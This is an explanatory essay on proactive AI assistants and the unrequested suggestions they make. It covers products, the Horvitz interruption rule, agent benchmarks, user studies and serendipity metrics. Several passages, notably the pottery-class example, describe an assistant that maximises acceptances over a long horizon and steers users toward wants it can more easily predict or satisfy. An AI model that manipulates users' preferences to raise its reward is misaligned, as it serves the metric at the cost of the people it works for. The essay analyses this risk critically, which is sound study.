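# AI assistants that make unrequested suggestions and change what their users want

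## What unrequested suggestions are and who makes them

An unrequested suggestion is a proposal the user did not ask for. A proactive assistant is an AI assistant that makes such suggestions, or otherwise starts conversations, without being asked. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it replied only after a person typed a question. By the end of 2026, several of the largest technology companies offer assistants that look through a person's mail, calendar and past conversations and suggest a refund to claim or a restaurant to visit. People are often glad to get these suggestions. But a suggestion can also change what a person wants, and the change may make the user easier to predict or please without making them any better off. Good changes are hard to tell from bad ones because someone whose wants have changed will often be pleased with the result either way.

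### Assistants that answer and assistants that start

*Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announces an OpenAI feature that prepares a set of updates for its user every day. OpenAI writes that using ChatGPT had until then "always meant coming to ask a question", and that this limited people to what they knew to ask for and left them to think of every next step themselves. At night, Pulse goes through the user's chats, stored memories and feedback, along with mail and calendar if the user has connected them. In the morning it presents a few cards, such as an idea for dinner or the next stage of training for a triathlon.

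One of the students who tried it early, Isaac Seiler, had been talking to ChatGPT about fitting days off around a grant period in Taiwan. The card that came back advised timing the trips to the dates when train tickets go on sale, which Seiler would never have looked for. That is about the best argument there is for an assistant that starts. (It is also a testimonial that OpenAI picked, and in the same announcement the company warns that Pulse may offer tips for a project the user has already finished.)

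Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a proposal for a workshop on human-computer interaction, that researchers and designers apply the word "proactive" to things with little in common. They distinguish reactive systems, which respond to instructions, from proactive ones, which anticipate needs and act without instructions. By that standard, many reminders and recommendations are not proactive. They also borrow a definition from organisational psychology, where proactive behaviour is self-initiated, looks ahead and aims to change something, which makes influence over the future its purpose rather than a side effect.

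The looser definition works better for a question about preferences, because a simple program that sends everyone the same notice about a salsa class can change how someone spends Thursday evenings as much as a system with a detailed model of that person's goals can.

OpenAI's dots are the most ambitious of the current products, at least as OpenAI describes them. *Introducing dots*, the launch page of 29 September 2026, calls them "always-on agents", meaning software that carries out tasks as well as producing text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do alone. The dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. The Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), states the ambition most clearly. It says that a dot learns its user's preferences and ways of thinking, and that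 its real worth shows when it delivers finished work before the user has thought of asking. OpenAI first offered dots to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and to Enterprise customers as a beta that was off by default. Since late October it has also been letting some American Pro users receive text messages that their dots send unprompted. On 2 December it extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

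Meta launched its own agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. People talk to it in an app or in WhatsApp, much as they would message a friend. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that the agent will remember what matters to a person, make unprompted suggestions and act on details mentioned only once. Muse carries no advertising, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), though Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reports that Muse ranked first in Apple's App Store two weeks after the launch, ahead of ChatGPT.

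Google's Dreambeans is the purest example because it runs no errands. It goes through the user's Google apps overnight and delivers only a small set of illustrated "stories" each morning. Google's *Meet Dreambeans, an app that connects you with what matters* announced the start of a test among American subscribers to its AI Ultra plan in June 2026. Any adult in the United States could use the app by 10 September, the date of Google's *Dreambeans* (2026), and Google Labs' product page, *Dreambeans*, now lists India as well.

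Users can get such suggestions with very little effort. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes tapping the dots tab on a phone, finishing a very short set-up and then, with no further input, receiving notifications about things the dot had flagged. Ortiz, a reporter who had long been sceptical of agents, found these notifications amazing, though one person's reaction is weak evidence of their quality. OpenAI's release notes describe a user who gives the dot a goal, but Ortiz received suggestions before giving it one.

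The makers promise that users stay in control, but they mostly mean control over actions. Meta has Muse check with the user before it sends an email or buys anything. A dot starts a refund request only once the user approves. These are sensible precautions against an agent that spends money badly, but they do little about influence, because users can't approve a suggestion before seeing it, and by then it may already have begun to change what they want. Users have some control over later suggestions. They can disconnect an app, tell Muse to forget something, or mark a Dreambeans story "Not for me", which changes future stories but not current ones.

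### How far a suggestion lies from the request

The makers' own examples differ in how much the user has already decided. They fall roughly into four groups, ordered by how far each suggestion is from what the user asked for.

The suggestions closest to what the user asked for are next steps in a task the user has already chosen and begun. In October OpenAI gave Codex, its programming tool, a feature that predicts the user's next message. After each reply a suggestion may appear in the message box, and the user can press Tab to accept it, edit it and then decide whether to send it. Another example is a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps the organiser rearrange the shifts.

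Suggestions a little further out offer a means to a goal the user has stated. In one of OpenAI's examples, a television goes on sale for $300 less a few weeks after the user bought it, and the dot notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and prepares a refund request. The buyer may never have told the dot to save money, but it would be pedantic to require that. A dot that watches for flats within a budget the user has set fits the description more exactly. OpenAI's example of an internet bill that suddenly rises is less clear-cut than it looks. Catching the increase serves a goal anyone would have, but "a better deal" may mean a slower connection, and then somebody has to decide whether the saving is worth the lost speed.

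Other suggestions offer new options within an interest the user already has. In Google's launch text for Dreambeans, the writer gets an email confirming a delivery of puppy treats, and the app responds with training tips. It also uses a calendar note about a visiting friend to suggest dog-friendly restaurants. Meta says Muse can suggest a menu for a dinner party the user is planning.

The suggestions that go furthest propose a new interest or goal. Google Labs says Dreambeans may suggest "topics to explore" and "things to try." That could include a story about dawn walks with local birdwatchers, sent to someone who has never been interested in birds. But nearly all the makers' examples show help with something the user already cares about. Suggestions of new interests or goals may be rare, or the makers may just think that help with something like a refund makes a better advertisement.

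The scale is awkward to apply in places because it measures distance from a particular person, so the dawn walk that is a new interest for one user is only a new option for another. It also depends on how much evidence makes an interest "known". One delivery of puppy treats might be a present for a neighbour, and a system that acts on details mentioned once will sometimes infer interests that people would not recognise as their own.

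Small steps also add up. Google's text moves from treats and training tips to dog parks and puppy classes. Suppose the suggestions continue to agility contests and then to weekends away at them. Each suggestion adds an option within an interest that the previous one strengthened, so someone who rates them separately will find each one modest, even though the last would have seemed absurd if it had come first.

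Requested and unrequested suggestions can be hard to tell apart. Social Media Today reports that Meta is developing a library of ideas for things Muse could do, because newcomers may not know where to begin. A user who picks an idea from the library and tells Muse to carry it out has made a request, but the idea came from Meta.

### Why the question sharpens with distance

A preference is a person's ranking of some options above others. It tends to show in choices and in considered judgements, which can conflict. For example, someone may watch clips until one in the morning but sincerely rank sleep higher. An assistant can draw on either. Pulse uses people's past chats, and it also lets them state preferences directly. One screen lists family-friendly hotels, one-of-a-kind experiences and affordable options as travel preferences to choose from.

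Near the close end of the scale, the user already has a preference against which to test the suggestion. They can check whether the refund arrived or whether the flat is within budget. A restaurant is less clear-cut, but the diner already has tastes and can judge after one evening. With a new interest, the user has no earlier preference to consult. Our non-birdwatcher has no real opinion of birdwatching before the first dawn walk, and the suggestion helps produce the one they form afterwards. Asking whether they are glad of the suggestion therefore means asking someone it has already changed to judge that change.

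New pursuits also take more away from a user's other interests than new means do. A refund takes nothing from the other things the user cares about, whereas a hobby takes evenings and money, usually from an older hobby. The user's earlier self, who valued the older hobby most, can no longer object.

Even suggestions close to what a user is already doing can change them. A programmer who accepts the predicted message fifty times a day may well come to work in the way the tool predicts. Suggestions further from what the user is doing can still be worth making. OpenAI's complaint that people can only ask for what they know to ask for applies most strongly to these, and plenty of people owe the great interest of their lives to a friend's passing remark. An assistant that never proposed anything new would avoid the risk of changing what its users want, but it would also withhold the most valuable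 thing it could offer.

### How such software chooses

Much of the vocabulary for unrequested suggestions comes from recommender systems, an older kind of software that chooses which items (films, songs, products, posts) to show each user. A recommender picks from a catalogue, usually to fill a page the user has opened. A proactive assistant must also decide whether a suggestion is worth the interruption, and it can suggest anything it can put into words. In practice the two overlap. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* described OpenAI's feature as "a new feed to scroll", while OpenAI and Google both stress that their daily collections end.

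A policy is the rule a system uses to pick what to show or do in each situation. For a film service it might be "after a comedy, show another comedy", though in real systems the rule is encoded in millions of learned numbers and can't be written out. A reward is the number that a system is trained to make large, such as clicks, acceptances or ratings. The horizon is the number of steps over which the system adds up reward when it chooses. A system with horizon $H$ picks whatever maximizes the expected value of $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H$, where $r_t$ is the reward from step $t$.

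The horizon can matter more than one would guess. Say that a film service makes one offer each evening and earns a reward of 1 whenever the viewer watches. Tonight it can offer a stand-alone film, which the viewer will watch with probability 0.6, or the first episode of a long series, with probability 0.4. The film leaves later evenings at 0.6 each. The episode, if the viewer watches it, lifts every later evening to 0.9, and otherwise they too stay at 0.6. With a horizon of one evening the film wins, 0.6 to 0.4. With a horizon of ten evenings the film brings an expected $10 \times 0.6 = 6$, and the series brings

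$$0.4 + 9 \times (0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.6) = 6.88.$$

Both calculations use the same viewer and the same reward, but the longer horizon reverses the choice. Neither calculation includes whether the viewer would rather have spent those evenings on something else.

An assistant's policy determines what it suggests and when it suggests nothing. Its reward could be based on whether users accept its suggestions, or on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Pulse and Dreambeans both collect. Its horizon, the period over which reward is counted, could end at the user's next tap or extend over the next year.

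### Mara and the pottery class

Mara, an imaginary user, asks her assistant only to keep her calendar and order her groceries. One week, among the reminders, it suggests a beginners' pottery class, though she has never mentioned pottery. She tries the class out of curiosity and comes to love it, and some months later she drops the choir she has sung in for years. If a friend asks, she says she is happy with how things have turned out.

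The pottery suggestion is at the far end of the scale, because pottery is neither part of keeping a calendar nor a way to keep the fridge full. We can't tell from the story why the assistant made it. Its policy may have selected pottery because old messages showed that Mara missed working with her hands. Or it may have done so because people with a weekly class keep regular hours, reorder the same supplies and accept more of the proposals that follow, which over a long horizon made an awkward first suggestion worth the risk. Her calendar and her pleasure in the class would look the same either way. Even if we knew the reason, we still wouldn't know whether the suggestion was good for her. She may have benefited from a self-serving proposal, and a well-meant one may have led her to give up a choir that she would have been wiser to keep.

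To judge whether the assistant served Mara or steered her toward wants that it could more easily predict or satisfy, it would help to know what she would be doing on those evenings if the assistant had kept to the groceries, and whether the class revealed a liking she already had or gave her a new one. It would also help to know what reward the assistant stood to gain from the switch, and whether Mara would still accept how the switch came about if she could see all of it.

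## When a suggestion is worth the interruption

Mara's assistant had to decide whether to suggest the pottery class. Software designers have had a rule for that decision since the 1990s: speak only if the expected benefit to the user exceeds the expected harm from interrupting. The rule is sound within limits, and most of the sensible advice about proactive assistants follows from it. But it takes what the user wants as fixed, and an unrequested suggestion can change that.

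### The rule and its arithmetic

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out the rule for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that ran on top of the Outlook mail program. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. It could then open the calendar with a draft appointment filled in, or leave the user alone.

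That makes four possible outcomes, because the user may or may not have the goal and the program may or may not act. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility and compares the averages, and only two differences end up mattering. Let $B$ be what users gain when help they want arrives instead of silence, let $C$ be what they lose when help they don't want arrives instead of silence, and let $p$ be the probability that they want it. Speaking is worth $pB - (1-p)C$ more than silence, which is positive whenever

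$$p > p^* = \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose a wanted suggestion benefits the user by 10 units and an unwanted one harms them by 2. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the suggestion, the expected value of making it is $10p - 2(1-p) = 12p - 2$, so the assistant should speak when $p$ exceeds one in six. Even if four out of five suggestions are unwanted, the user gains an average of 0.4 units per suggestion.

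The threshold depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in another task. If the harm rises from 2 to 10, the chance that the user wants the help has to exceed one half. The threshold is lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more when help fails to come. Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests an ending for a half-typed sentence, is about as mild as an interruption gets, because the writer can just keep typing. If the harm from a wrong guess is 0.1, the threshold is about one in a hundred.

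The program can also ask first. Suppose that opening the calendar has a value of 10 if the user wants it and −2 if not, while asking has a value of 9 if the user wants it and −1 if not. Asking is then better than silence once the chance that the user wants the calendar exceeds 10%, and acting is better than asking once it exceeds 50%. Horvitz's scheme has two such thresholds, and LookOut let users set them by hand. Mutlu still teaches the choice as act, ask or wait in *AI as Design Material*, lecture slides for a course on interaction design.

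Waiting a few seconds before showing a suggestion can make users much more likely to accept it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a programming assistant whose users accepted 4.9% of its suggestions when they appeared immediately, 15.4% after a fixed delay, and 18.6% when the delay adapted to the programmer's behaviour. The three phases ran one after another, so something else may also have changed, but it would need a large effect to explain a threefold rise by itself.

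Nobody knows exactly how much an interruption burdens a user, and the burden differs between people. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) scores an assistant by its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the attention it demands from the user, where $\lambda$ is the amount of reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that demand. Since $\lambda$ is unknown, the paper reports the value at which two assistants score equally. A user whose $\lambda$ is higher than that is better off with the assistant that asks less.

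In *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026), An surveys the 27 years since LookOut and finds two bodies of research that hardly cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers rigorously worked out how much an interruption disrupts people, but their software could do little once it had interrupted. The agents of 2024 to 2026 can do much more, but their makers have rediscovered this disruption only in parts, as false alarms in one paper and mental load in another. An's own decision rule is still Horvitz's, shortened to one line.

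### How an agent observes, proposes and acts

In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone for testing proactive agents. A second language model plays the phone's owner and has to open apps and move from screen to screen as a person would.

The agent starts in observe mode. It receives the user's actions and the full text of every notification, and it can read any app but can't change anything. It ends each turn by waiting or sending the user a proposal. If a flatmate texts that the soap has run out while the user has a half-finished shopping list, the agent might propose adding soap. If the user accepts, the agent switches to execute mode, gets full access to every app, and carries out the proposal on its own until it finishes or finds the task impossible. If the user refuses, it goes back to observing.

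In this design, the user consents to one plan at a time. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Proactive Service Agents*, would keep permission entirely separate from acceptance. In their model, the agent keeps a ledger of what the user has verifiably authorised, and accepting a suggestion doesn't change it. For example, a user who accepts a suggestion to buy soap hasn't authorised the agent to do their shopping.

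Nathani and colleagues score an agent on two fractions:

$$R_{\text{accept}} = \frac{\text{proposals the user accepts}}{\text{proposals the agent makes}}, \qquad R_{\text{succeed}} = \frac{\text{user's goals fulfilled}}{\text{user's goals}}.$$

Seven models were tested on 143 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, each succeeding about 42% of the time. Claude interrupted less often, making proposals on 12.8% of turns compared with Gemini's 19.1%, and users accepted 78.2% of its proposals compared with 67.1% of Gemini's. Much stronger models have since replaced both. The small model Qwen 3 4B had 63.7% of its proposals accepted but succeeded only 18.5% of the time. Users decide on a proposal before the agent does the work, so an agent can have a high acceptance rate and still fail most of the time.

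Many of the weaker models' proposals came too early. For example, a model might propose scheduling a meeting based on an email when the simulated user had seen only the email's first line in a notification. The user would often read the email first. It responded this way to about three-quarters of Gemma 3 4B's proposals.

The simulated user has its goals from the start and accepts a plan if it believes the plan will serve one of them. Nathani and colleagues concede that it doesn't get tired or vary in how trusting it is. It also doesn't grow to like new things. Such a user is reasonable for testing whether an agent can spot a missing bar of soap, but the paper also suggests using acceptance and success as rewards for training agents, and those agents would then deal with people whose goals can change.

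Another, simpler defect of acceptance rate is that it doesn't count the times an assistant is right to stay quiet. In *HALO* (2026), human judges rated what agents did at many moments, including those when the agents did nothing. Of two Gemini models compared at 623 such moments, the one that intervened more often, by 29 percentage points, scored 15 points lower on acceptability. It gained 6 points from extra accepted interventions but lost 21 by intervening when the judges would have approved of silence. Of two Qwen models, the one that intervened more did better, so quieter is not always better. But an evaluator who looked only at accepted proposals would have missed most of what went wrong with the more active Gemini model.

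### What happened when people tried it

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) studies people whose content feed has gone stale but who can't say what they would rather see. In the prototype, a button appears after the user has scrolled past about 20 items. A user who taps it gets a remark about the feed (for example, that it is three-quarters food and fashion but the user sometimes lingers on travel posts), a few options to click, and at most one follow-up question. New content then gradually appears in the feed.

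Twenty-eight people browsed feeds that the researchers had deliberately made repetitive, with about 80% of posts from two or three categories. Everyone first tried a plain feed and a search bar. Then 14 people used the prototype, while the other 14 used the same language model in a chat panel that asked how it could help and then waited. Prototype users looked at 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 in the chat group, and gave higher ratings for serendipity. On a seven-point scale, they rated the acceptability of the AI's initiative at 5.61, compared with 4.18 in the chat group. Perceived control was 5.14 with the prototype and 4.89 with the chat panel, but the difference was not significant.

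Xie and Qi conclude that having the AI speak first did not make users feel less in control, but their study of 28 people was too small to establish this. Based on the spread of the scores, the true difference could be anything from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about one. The AI can also influence users a good deal while they still feel in control, since users of the prototype mostly picked from a handful of directions that the AI had written.

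It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the AI going first. The prototype had options to click, while the chat panel had an empty box, and half of the chat group didn't open the panel in the first five minutes. Several of them said later that they hadn't known what to say. Eleven of the 14 said, when asked, that they would have preferred the AI to start, though elsewhere the paper gives the number as five.

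In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor for a week and let them write what they liked. Each writer set up AI "partners", gave each one a job, such as finding evidence or arguing back, and chose when it should step in. When it did, a small tag with the partner's name appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. A writer who clicked the tag got a suggestion phrased as a question and could also have the partner edit the draft.

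The partners stepped in 1,100 times. Writers ignored 58% of these interventions, used 20% as inspiration and had the partner carry out 22%. They still rated the support 8.11 out of 10 for helpfulness. They evidently didn't mind the interventions they ignored, because a tag that fades by itself takes only a glance. Such a tag can be worth showing even if the writer usually passes it over. The study had no comparison group, and everyone in it already used AI for writing at least weekly, so the rating may overstate how helpful the interventions are.

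The two studies' design advice overlaps considerably. Xie and Qi recommend describing what users have been doing without telling them what they should do, changing nothing until they click, and replacing only 20 to 30% of the feed at a time. Zhang and colleagues say ignoring a suggestion should take no effort. They also recommend treating a pause in typing as a reason to check whether the writer needs help, since writers ignored 64% of the tags that followed a pause but only 35% of those that appeared after they had selected some text. They would reserve direct editing for moments when writers already know what they want to say.

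In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) let 16 participants set what an assistant could perceive separately from how much it could join in, a control that most products lack. Some participants gave it full access to their screen and speech but restricted it to questions or silence. Participants could also look up occasions when the assistant had evaluated whether to speak and stayed silent.

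Nearly all this advice makes interruptions less disruptive, which is good for users in the short run. But the rule sets a lower threshold for less disruptive interruptions, so a well-designed assistant has grounds to make many more suggestions than LookOut did.

### What past behaviour leaves out

The rule requires an estimate of $p$. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* that a system that anticipates needs can suggest only what past evidence supports and what its set of candidates can express. Better prediction improves the timing of its suggestions but doesn't help it detect that it is missing something important about the user. They add that acting early can destroy the evidence of a mistake. If the user goes along with a plan that doesn't address what they need, the system records a success and becomes more confident.

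The consequences are worst for suggestions far from anything the user has asked for. If someone has never shown interest in birds, the assistant will assign a tiny $p$ to a dawn walk with birdwatchers and won't suggest it, even though it might have been the best suggestion of the year. A designer could get the walk suggested by raising the benefit. If a new lifelong interest is worth 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold drops to about one in 500. But then $p$ and the benefit are both guesses, and a designer who guesses high enough could justify suggesting almost anything.

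Kaur and colleagues' objection applies better to recommenders, which have fixed catalogues, than to assistants built on language models. A user's past behavior can also reveal interests they hadn't noticed. One of Xie and Qi's participants learned from the prototype that they had been pausing on outdoor posts, and then found that they wanted to see hiking and camping. But without such earlier signs of an interest, an assistant can only go by what people in general like.

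### When repetition makes the suggestion welcome

Suppose the values are the same as before and there is a 10% chance that Mara wants the pottery class when the assistant first considers suggesting it. Speaking is worth $12 \times 0.10 - 2 = -0.8$, so under the rule the assistant should say nothing. Suppose it suggests the class once a week anyway, and each mention makes the idea a little more familiar and raises the chance by two percentage points. Over the first four weeks, the value of speaking is $-0.8$, $-0.56$, $-0.32$ and $-0.08$. In the fifth week the chance is 18% and the value is $+0.16$, so the suggestion passes. The class hasn't changed, and the suggestion passes only because the assistant made four earlier ones that it should not have made under the rule.

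The rule arguably did its job by forbidding the first four, but a system with a long horizon may accept those early losses. And if the suggestion is just another card in a morning digest, the penalty for an unwanted showing might be 0.2 instead of 2. The threshold is then about 2%, and the pottery class passes every week from the first.

In Horvitz's equations, $p$ is the probability that the user has a goal, given the evidence, and the program's own action doesn't affect whether the user has that goal. This was a fair assumption for LookOut, because opening a calendar rarely makes anyone want a meeting. It causes trouble with pottery, where $p$ can rise because the assistant has learned more about Mara or because Mara has changed, and the rule treats both the same way. Tang and colleagues' model does allow the agent's actions to change the user's goals and preferences. Its reward includes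 "user-endorsed" long-term benefit, but this leaves open whether the endorsement should come from the user before or after the change.

The two points a week are invented, and there is little direct evidence for anything like them. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed only action and horror films to 50 users simulated by language models, and they tended to rate those genres higher after more than 20 pages. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied people and found that how useful and close an AI seemed depended more on sustained exposure to it than on personalisation, but this concerns the assistant rather than any particular suggestion. The writers in Zhang and colleagues' study grew more satisfied by about a third of a point per session, which may only mean that they got better at setting up their partners. However, one writer said that a suggestion "became like a kind of my idea".

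Mara's acceptance in week five shows only that she preferred saying yes to saying no at that moment, on that screen. She may not have thought much about it. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students accepted 65% of flawed AI suggestions about their writing, but only 41% when they had to justify each decision in writing. Their acceptance of sound suggestions didn't fall, so they seem to have accepted many of the flawed ones because they weren't paying attention. The writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) readily accepted sentences they only loosely agreed with, because accepting was easiest. In an early trial, a researcher posing as an AI made 70 unrequested interventions, and people took up 38. Khan and colleagues read this as a sign that the help was usable, not that it was the best thing to have done.

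Defenders of the rule can reply that an assistant can count more than clicks. It can also count dismissals, later regret and ratings collected months afterwards, and this would help. If each of Mara's four dismissals subtracts 2, together they offset 8 of the 10 gained from her acceptance. A fifth dismissal would bring the total to zero, so an assistant scored on the total can't profit from pestering her indefinitely. Suppose also that 30% of the people who accept come to regret it, and that a regretted class is worth $-5$. The average benefit of an acceptance then falls from 10 to 5.5, and the threshold rises from 17% to 27%. Mara wouldn't reach that threshold until the tenth week, after nine dismissals that subtract a total of 18.

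Any assistant judged on acceptances alone should have these corrections. They help much less with the morning card, which takes almost no effort to dismiss and which many users will ignore without dismissing. They also need an outcome to count. Health apps, An notes, already learn when to send prompts by randomly choosing whether to send one at each opportunity and checking a validated short-term result. Assistants that can suggest anything have no agreed result like this. Tang and colleagues want evidence of what would have happened if the agent had made no suggestion, which acceptances, dismissals and ratings can't supply by themselves.

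Delayed ratings will identify a class that turned out to be dull or too expensive. But they also come from someone the suggestion has already changed, such as Mara, who gives the class top marks a year later.

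## Serendipity and how it is measured

Researchers who study recommender systems call a suggestion serendipitous if it is both unexpected and valuable to the person who gets it. For example, Mara wasn't looking for a pottery class, but she came to love the one her assistant suggested. Researchers have tried to design for serendipity since the early 2000s, because systems that only predict what people will like tend to show them more of what they already know. They have proposed dozens of metrics to test whether these designs work. Most of the metrics have little to do with how people feel about what they are shown, and even the better ones can't distinguish a taste the person already had from one the system created.

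### What the words mean

Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in 1754, after a fairy tale about three princes who made discoveries by accident and good judgment. *SPADE* (Vente, Peirsman and colleagues, 2026) describes recommender suggestions that look like lucky finds to the user, although the algorithm picked them on purpose.

Researchers usually define serendipity in terms of simpler properties, which are easy to confuse. Suppose Mara also uses a music service, where she plays almost nothing but choral music.

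An item is relevant if a listener likes it or would like it. The Requiem she plays every Sunday is relevant, but it isn't novel or unexpected, since she knows it well and expects to see it. An item is novel if she doesn't know it. A new recording of a mass by a choir she has never heard of is novel, but it isn't unexpected if the service always offers her masses, and it isn't relevant if she finds it dull. An item is unexpected if it differs from what she thought she would get. A Christmas carol in July is unexpected, but it isn't novel if she has known it all her life, and it isn't relevant if she is sick of it.

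Diversity is a property of a list rather than of any single item, and is often computed as the average dissimilarity between all pairs of items. If Mara's list contains nine choral records and a daily news bulletin, the bulletin makes the list more diverse, even though she sees it every morning and always skips it.

An album of Tuvan throat singing might be serendipitous for a listener who had never heard of it, would never have predicted it, and loves it.

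### Eight definitions, and then some

*Serendipity in Recommender Systems* (Kotkov, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature into eight, each of which requires relevance, one of two kinds of novelty, and one of four kinds of unexpectedness. Novelty can be strict, meaning the user had never heard of the item, or "motivational", meaning they had heard of it but tried it only because of the recommendation. Unexpectedness can mean that the user didn't expect to like the item, wouldn't have found it alone, finds it unlike their usual choices, or didn't expect the system to recommend it. If a colleague had once mentioned throat singing to Mara, the album would fail the four definitions that require strict novelty but could still meet the other four.

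The choice of definition considerably changes the measured rate of serendipity, even when the users and their answers are the same. Kotkov asked 475 users of the film site MovieLens about films they had watched and rated highly. In 437 cases, the user had either discovered the film through the site or decided to watch it because of the site. Under the broadest of the eight definitions, which requires that the user had never heard of the film and wouldn't have found it alone, 41% of those cases were serendipitous. Under the strictest, which requires that the user had never heard of the film and was surprised that the site picked it, 14% were. Counting every case that meets at least one of the eight definitions gives 69%.

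The survey also asked users whether each film had made them interested in a wider selection of films. Serendipitous films did this more than other films the users liked, under seven of the eight definitions. But Kotkov found no significant difference in how glad people were to have watched them, and people enjoyed films less when they hadn't expected to like them. So the clearest difference was that people said the serendipitous films had changed what they wanted. These results are self-reported and cover only films that users had already rated well, but they fit poorly with the view that serendipity is simply a better kind of satisfaction.

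Other researchers use definitions outside these eight. *Deep Learning Models for Serendipity Recommendations* (Fu, Niu and Maher, 2023) lists about twenty, including one that counts old but unpopular items as serendipitous and another that requires restaurants to be spread across the area a person frequents. *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), an interview study, defines the experience as an encounter that feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. In *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026), a questionnaire built on that definition, "refreshing" can include rediscovering something from one's childhood, which strict definitions of novelty exclude.

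Binst and Smets think the disagreement is partly real, because serendipity comes in several "flavors". In one of their examples, someone who already needs an idea for a date comes across a candlelit bar nearby while scrolling through videos. In another, someone reading the news on Reddit comes across a video about foraging and ends up deep in foraging communities. Most of the formulas below would treat the two alike, even though only the second person gained a new interest.

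### The main formulas

The simplest family of metrics measures distance from the user's history. Write $I_u$ for the set of items that user $u$ has already chosen and $\text{sim}(i,j)$ for the similarity of two items, from 0 to 1. Then the unexpectedness of item $i$ is

$$\text{unexp}(i,u) = \frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{j \in I_u}\bigl(1 - \text{sim}(i,j)\bigr).$$

Similarity can be based on content, such as shared categories, or on audiences, so that two records are similar if the same people play both. Some versions use the distance to the nearest item in the user's history instead of the average distance to all the items in it. *Challenges of Serendipity in Recommender Systems*, by Kotkov, Veijalainen and Wang, points out that a system can score well on distance and relevance separately without ever offering a serendipitous item, by mixing unfamiliar items the user dislikes with familiar ones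 they like.

A second family compares a recommender with a deliberately simple one. Let $R_u$ be the items recommended to the user, $PM$ the items a primitive method would recommend (the most popular ones, say), and $E_u$ the items the user would expect from their own history. With $\text{rel}_u(i)$ equal to 1 for a relevant item and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{ser}(u) = \frac{1}{|R_u|}\sum_{i \in R_u \setminus (E_u \cup PM)} \text{rel}_u(i).$$

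Suppose the service recommends ten records, of which four are chart hits and two others resemble what Mara already plays. If she likes three of the remaining four, the score is 0.3. But the score depends heavily on the primitive method. If the chart were twice as long and included two of the three records she liked, the score would drop to 0.1, even though she would have heard the same records.

The third family multiplies unexpectedness by relevance, so an item needs some of each to score above zero. The table lists three items, each with its average similarity to Mara's history and a relevance between 0 and 1. The last column adds unexpectedness and relevance instead, with 70% of the weight on relevance.

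| Item | Similarity | Relevance | Distance alone | (1 − similarity) × relevance | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Requiem | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Throat singing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Thrash metal | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.355 |

Distance alone ranks thrash metal first, which is absurd. The product ranks throat singing far ahead, with the other two nearly tied at the bottom, thrash metal because it has little relevance and the Requiem because it has little surprise. The weighted sum ranks the Requiem first because its high relevance makes up for its near-total lack of surprise. This weighting comes from a published system for recommending places to visit.

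Vente and colleagues argue that most metrics consider either the user's history or an item's popularity but not both, so a worldwide hit can count as serendipitous just because it is missing from one person's history. They instead plot every item by popularity and similarity, draw the frontier of items that no other item beats on both, and score each item by its distance from that frontier. For one user, who mostly watched dramas and thrillers, this method identified *Retroactive*, a little-known science-fiction film from 1997. The metric counts only items that the user went on to choose in the recorded data. This excludes irrelevant oddities, but it also means that the score depends on items people found without the recommender being tested.

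### Do the formulas track what people feel?

*User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of users of Mobile Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. Each volunteer saw one product chosen by one of four algorithms, then rated how unexpected, novel, pleasantly surprising and timely it was, and how well it matched their interests. They also took a ten-question test of curiosity. The researchers could ask about serendipity directly because Chinese has an everyday word for it. After discarding careless answers, they compared the ratings of the remaining 11,429 users with 23 existing metrics and three extensions.

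Twenty-two of the metrics measured only surprise, based on the user's clicks or the product's popularity. Their correlation with how unexpected people found the product was at most 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation with felt serendipity was 0.037, for the average distance between products in the shop's category tree. The other 21 were all negative, though some only barely. The algorithm that showed everyone the most-clicked product got the highest ratings for unexpectedness and the lowest for serendipity.

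Multiplying the five best measures of surprise by relevance raised the correlation to between 0.50 and 0.62. Multiplying by timeliness as well raised it to between 0.67 and 0.72, and the curiosity test raised it slightly more.

These numbers overstate how well serendipity can be predicted. Users rated relevance and timeliness on the same form, about the same product and at the same moment as they rated serendipity, so all three ratings may largely reflect the same opinion of the product. The surprise measures alone had almost no relation to serendipity, so nearly all of the predictive power probably came from the relevance answers.

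The product of relevance and distance depends heavily on how distance is measured. When Chen and colleagues replaced the average distance between product categories with the distance to the nearest past item, the correlation fell to about 0.01, even with relevance included. The likely reason is that the average user had clicked on 1,522 items in three months. Almost any item has a close match in a history that long, so its distance is zero, and multiplying by zero removes the effect of the relevance answer.

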